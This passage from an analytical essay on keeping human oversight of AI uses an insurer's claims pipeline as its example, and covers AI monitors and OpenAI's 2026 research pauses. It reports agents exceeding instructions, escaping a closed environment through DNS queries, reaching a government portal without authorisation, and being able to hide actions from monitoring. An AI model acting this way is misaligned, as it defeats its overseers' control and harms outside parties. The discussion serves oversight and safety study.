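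OpenAI's experience with a model that can work on a task for a long time shows the benefit of limiting use at first. In a July 2026 post, OpenAI said that earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their environment, whereas this one often looked for ways around them. In one internal test, the company told the model to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service, but it followed the public benchmark's instructions to post them to the website GitHub. OpenAI discovered such failures during limited internal use, paused access and later restored it with new monitoring.

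Most of the evidence that limits work comes from cases where they were missing. Knight Capital's account limit, for example, was not linked to an automatic stop. Limits also tend to loosen, because each exception saves time and looks reasonable. Stix and colleagues want organisations to weigh what they gain from less oversight against what the extra permissions could allow. They also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions.

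Too many limits cause approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues suggest reserving approval for decisions that need human judgement, and letting an agent complete a logical unit of work before a person reviews all the changes together. A programmer can often undo a batch of changes to a file after such a review. The insurer would have to hold its letters until the review, because it cannot take them back once they reach patients.

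### Keeping a way back

An organisation can stop a system without unacceptable disruption only if it has something to put in its place. The insurer needs people who can judge claims, files they can read without the software, and a rehearsed procedure covering who may stop the pipeline and what happens next.

The insurer could keep 30 clerks in addition to its six reviewers. At $200 a day each, they would cost $6,000 a day, or $0.50 per claim, out of an average profit of $30. In an emergency, the 36 people could decide about 1,500 claims a day, an eighth of the total, which would cover all the urgent claims if one in ten is urgent. On ordinary days, the clerks could decide a random selection of claims by hand, which would keep them in practice and give the insurer a set of decisions that its model had not influenced.

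A fallback does not have to be as good as the system it replaces. During a short stop, the insurer could provisionally pay every claim that the pipeline would have refused. In the example above, this would cost at most $1.69 million a day, nearly five days' profit, and the insurer could recover part of it later. That might be acceptable for a single day. Managers could then stop a faulty pipeline without leaving patients without money.

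Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. They say the test should cover expertise, institutional knowledge, and the "deliberative infrastructure" in which people discuss and settle questions. For a serious test, the insurer would stop the pipeline for one district without warning on an ordinary day and measure how long the clerks took to clear the urgent claims. Stix and colleagues add that emergency plans should be easy to carry out. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and AWS had no procedure for restoring its expired leases.

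The case for keeping spare staff rests on such failures and on arithmetic, since nobody has compared otherwise similar organisations with and without spare staff. These staff are also an obvious target for savings, because in most years managers cannot see any problem that they prevented.

### Using AI to check AI

Suppose a second model reads all 12,000 claims and flags 90 per cent of the 120 wrong decisions and 1 per cent of the correct ones. It will flag about 227 claims, which the six reviewers have time to read. If they catch 60 per cent of the errors in these claims, they will correct about 65 a day, compared with 1.5 under random sampling. The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the second model flagged 5 per cent of the correct decisions, the reviewers would receive about 700 claims a day and could read little more than a third of them.

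Developers have reported good results with this method. Anthropic's automated check blocked far more of the dangerous commands in its study than the testers did. OpenAI's monitor can pause an agent's session and alert the user. OpenAI says the monitor caught considerably more misaligned actions when the company replayed past cases, and that the ones it still missed were low in severity. Both companies assessed their own products, and a replay tests a monitor on failures that people have already found.

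Checking every action takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 per cent of that needed to run the models it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose what share of its total computing this covers.

Checking the second model is harder. In the example, it passes about 11,770 claims a day, including 12 wrong ones. If the reviewers spend their remaining 25 readings on random claims from this group, they will see an error about once every 39 working days and recognise one about once every 65. The model could start missing twice as many errors, and the reviewers would need many months to notice. Engineers can learn much more by planting errors, because they know the right answers. A hundred planted errors would show whether the model still catches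 about 90 per cent, though again only for errors that people have foreseen. People are least likely to foresee the errors that the two models share because they learned from similar data.

A clever agent could also learn to avoid the monitor. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. They could check the monitoring only because OpenAI gave them access.

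### Signs that control is slipping

An organisation that measures only its pipeline's speed and cost will not notice when its reviewers stop contributing. Four indicators could show this earlier, but all four are proxies for reviewers' contribution, and a change in any of them can have a harmless explanation.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Harmless explanation | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
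| Time per review | It falls while the approval rate stays the same, or does not rise for harder claims | Reviewers have become more skilled | They leave a file open while doing something else |
| Override rate | It falls over the months, or towards the end of a shift | The pipeline's decisions have improved | They overturn a few trivial refusals to reach the expected rate |
| Planted errors missed | The share rises | The newer planted errors are harder | Reviewers warn each other, or managers plant obvious errors |
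| Time to restore manual operation | It grows from one rehearsal to the next | The insurer has more claims | Managers announce the rehearsal or choose a quiet day |

The indicators are more informative together. If reviews become faster and reviewers still catch the planted errors, they have probably become more skilled. If the override rate falls and reviewers miss more planted errors, the rate is unlikely to have fallen because the pipeline improved. Mitchell and colleagues would also track whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's summaries become more confident as its overseers tire.

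Such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and employers may use the data to judge individual workers. This would give reviewers a strong reason to game the figures. The insurer could reduce the temptation by reporting results only for the whole team and having someone outside the claims department plant the errors. Managers also have reasons to game the figures, particularly if a regulator reads them, so the regulator might have to choose the day of the rehearsal.

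Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum level of human participation in decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement settles a decision, in high-stakes fields such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. They would set the level for each field according to what legitimacy and reversibility require there, and track the composition of these groups over the years, since each change may not look alarming on its own. For example, if a five-member committee decides by majority, requiring at least three human members would ensure that every majority includes at least one person.

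A minimum level of human participation is easy to verify, but it guarantees only that people are present. The insurer could meet it by requiring a reviewer's approval for every refusal. Each reviewer would then hold a veto, but the veto of a reviewer who approved everything would be worth no more than the one that brought the robot's action back to −2. A participation rule therefore also needs a test of performance, such as planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

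### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI halted parts of its research three times. These pauses are a rare test of whether the operator of a very capable system can still stop it.

| What OpenAI halted | Reason | What resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, from July | The attack on Hugging Face | Individual runs, after case-by-case checks |
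| Reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run | The attack, and signs that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities | Training after two weeks, and the largest run on 28 August |
| One training run on 20 September, then all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | An agent reached the internet from a closed environment | Training and internal use on 1 October, but not the run involved |

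The first two rows follow OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), except for the date of 28 August, which comes from its later post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, a significant number of Astra runs were still on hold until safer environments were ready. Smaller training runs continued throughout, partly to test the safeguards.

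The pauses show that OpenAI was able and willing to stop large, expensive projects for days or weeks. It appears to have been weaker at understanding warning signs. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission. On 5 July, after an outage, the company opened a security incident and later rebuilt the affected system. According to OpenAI, it then resumed its hacking tests before anyone understood what the message board meant for containment. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

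In September's incident, the agent had to identify the writer of a blog post. When its search tool failed, it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through the domain name system. Dalmacija Danas' *OpenAI zaustavio rad na najnaprednijim AI modelima* reports that the monitor flagged this about 15 minutes after the agent received an outside answer and that a person took up the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

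In August, OpenAI had said that it expected its teams to pause any activity that triggered a highest-priority alert unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this alert had the highest priority, the teams missed the deadline by about two hours. It may have had a lower priority, because the monitor rated some similar cases as less severe than OpenAI expected, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. In some cases, OpenAI took an alert to mean that an agent had failed to get out because it had not found the information it was searching for, although its requests had reached outside services.

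OpenAI then paused much more than the run that had gone wrong. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes the company's explanation that its safety case, the argument for why the work was safe, had assumed that the model "could not access the live internet". Once that assumption failed, the company could not rely on it for other runs either. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research environments and found several ways to do it. Training resumed after eleven days, by OpenAI's count. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

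Stopping a system also depends on somebody noticing the problem. On 18 June, another OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal while looking for medicine spending figures. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The authorities said the agent had not accessed any personal data. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

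#### A 35-second stop

In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself fails. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, adds that every research job involving agents must now be linked to an approved safety case. The central system is a sensible response to the September failure because stopping a job no longer depends on that job's own software.

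The 35 seconds start only once a person or monitoring program has decided to stop. In September, most of the delay came after a person had taken up the alert. The new system would have saved nearly all of that time if staff spent it trying to carry out the stop, but very little if they spent it deciding whether to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alarms led to a stop.

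#### Pausing without an incident

All three of OpenAI's pauses followed either an incident or evidence of a dangerous ability, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had caused the delay his company announced on 30 November. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue, which will make up for part of the lost time, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

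Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one, but Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the gap to competition and to investors who want new models quickly. Amodei thinks only a law can make all companies comply.

The pauses at both companies mainly affected research and development, where the people whose work was disrupted were also the ones who decided to pause. Stopping a model that hospitals and banks use every day would be harder, because it would disrupt people who had no part in the decision and might have no clerks to take over the work.

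### Leaving routine decisions to machines

Some people think humans should stop reviewing routine decisions and let machines settle individual cases, while people set the goals and limits and hear appeals. The insurer's figures support this view. Its six reviewers can read about 2 per cent of the claims, but a manager who corrects a badly chosen limit improves every later decision that the limit affects.

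Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight that would allow such a division. In real-time oversight, a person corrects single results before they do harm, as when a radiologist changes an AI-written report. Systemic oversight involves reviewing many cases over days or weeks and changing the system or the work around it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts, for example when a hospital's compliance officer uses patients' reports to demand that developers retrain a model. An organisation that left routine decisions to machines would reduce the real-time layer and rely on the others.

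The objection is that deciding cases is how people learn what the goals and limits should be. A manager who once worked as a clerk knows that patients with rare diseases often have incomplete files, and will see why a rule that rejects incomplete files is dangerous. Her successor, who has seen only monthly totals, may not see the danger. Appeals would correct some of the successor's mistakes, but only for patients who appeal. The people who hear appeals also need to be able to judge a claim without a score.

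Managers can acquire this knowledge without doing casework themselves, but somebody in the organisation, or somebody whom it can consult, has to keep doing it. An airline's head of safety does not have to fly every day because there are pilots to ask. The insurer's managers could interview patients, visit hospitals and commission audits, but an auditor needs someone who can say whether a refusal was right.

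Preserving this knowledge takes far fewer people than deciding every case. The insurer would need 286 clerks to read all its claims, but 30 could maintain the skill, train newcomers and tell managers what the totals leave out. The insurer could then leave most routine decisions to the pipeline without losing the ability to judge them. It would be paying those 30 clerks for their knowledge rather than their output, and a competitor that employed none could charge $0.50 less per claim, so a regulator might have to require every insurer to employ them.

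Retaining staff can preserve the skills for tasks that people have already done by hand. But nobody has ever had the job of reading 70,000 messages between AI agents in time to stop an attack, so retained staff have no such skill to preserve.
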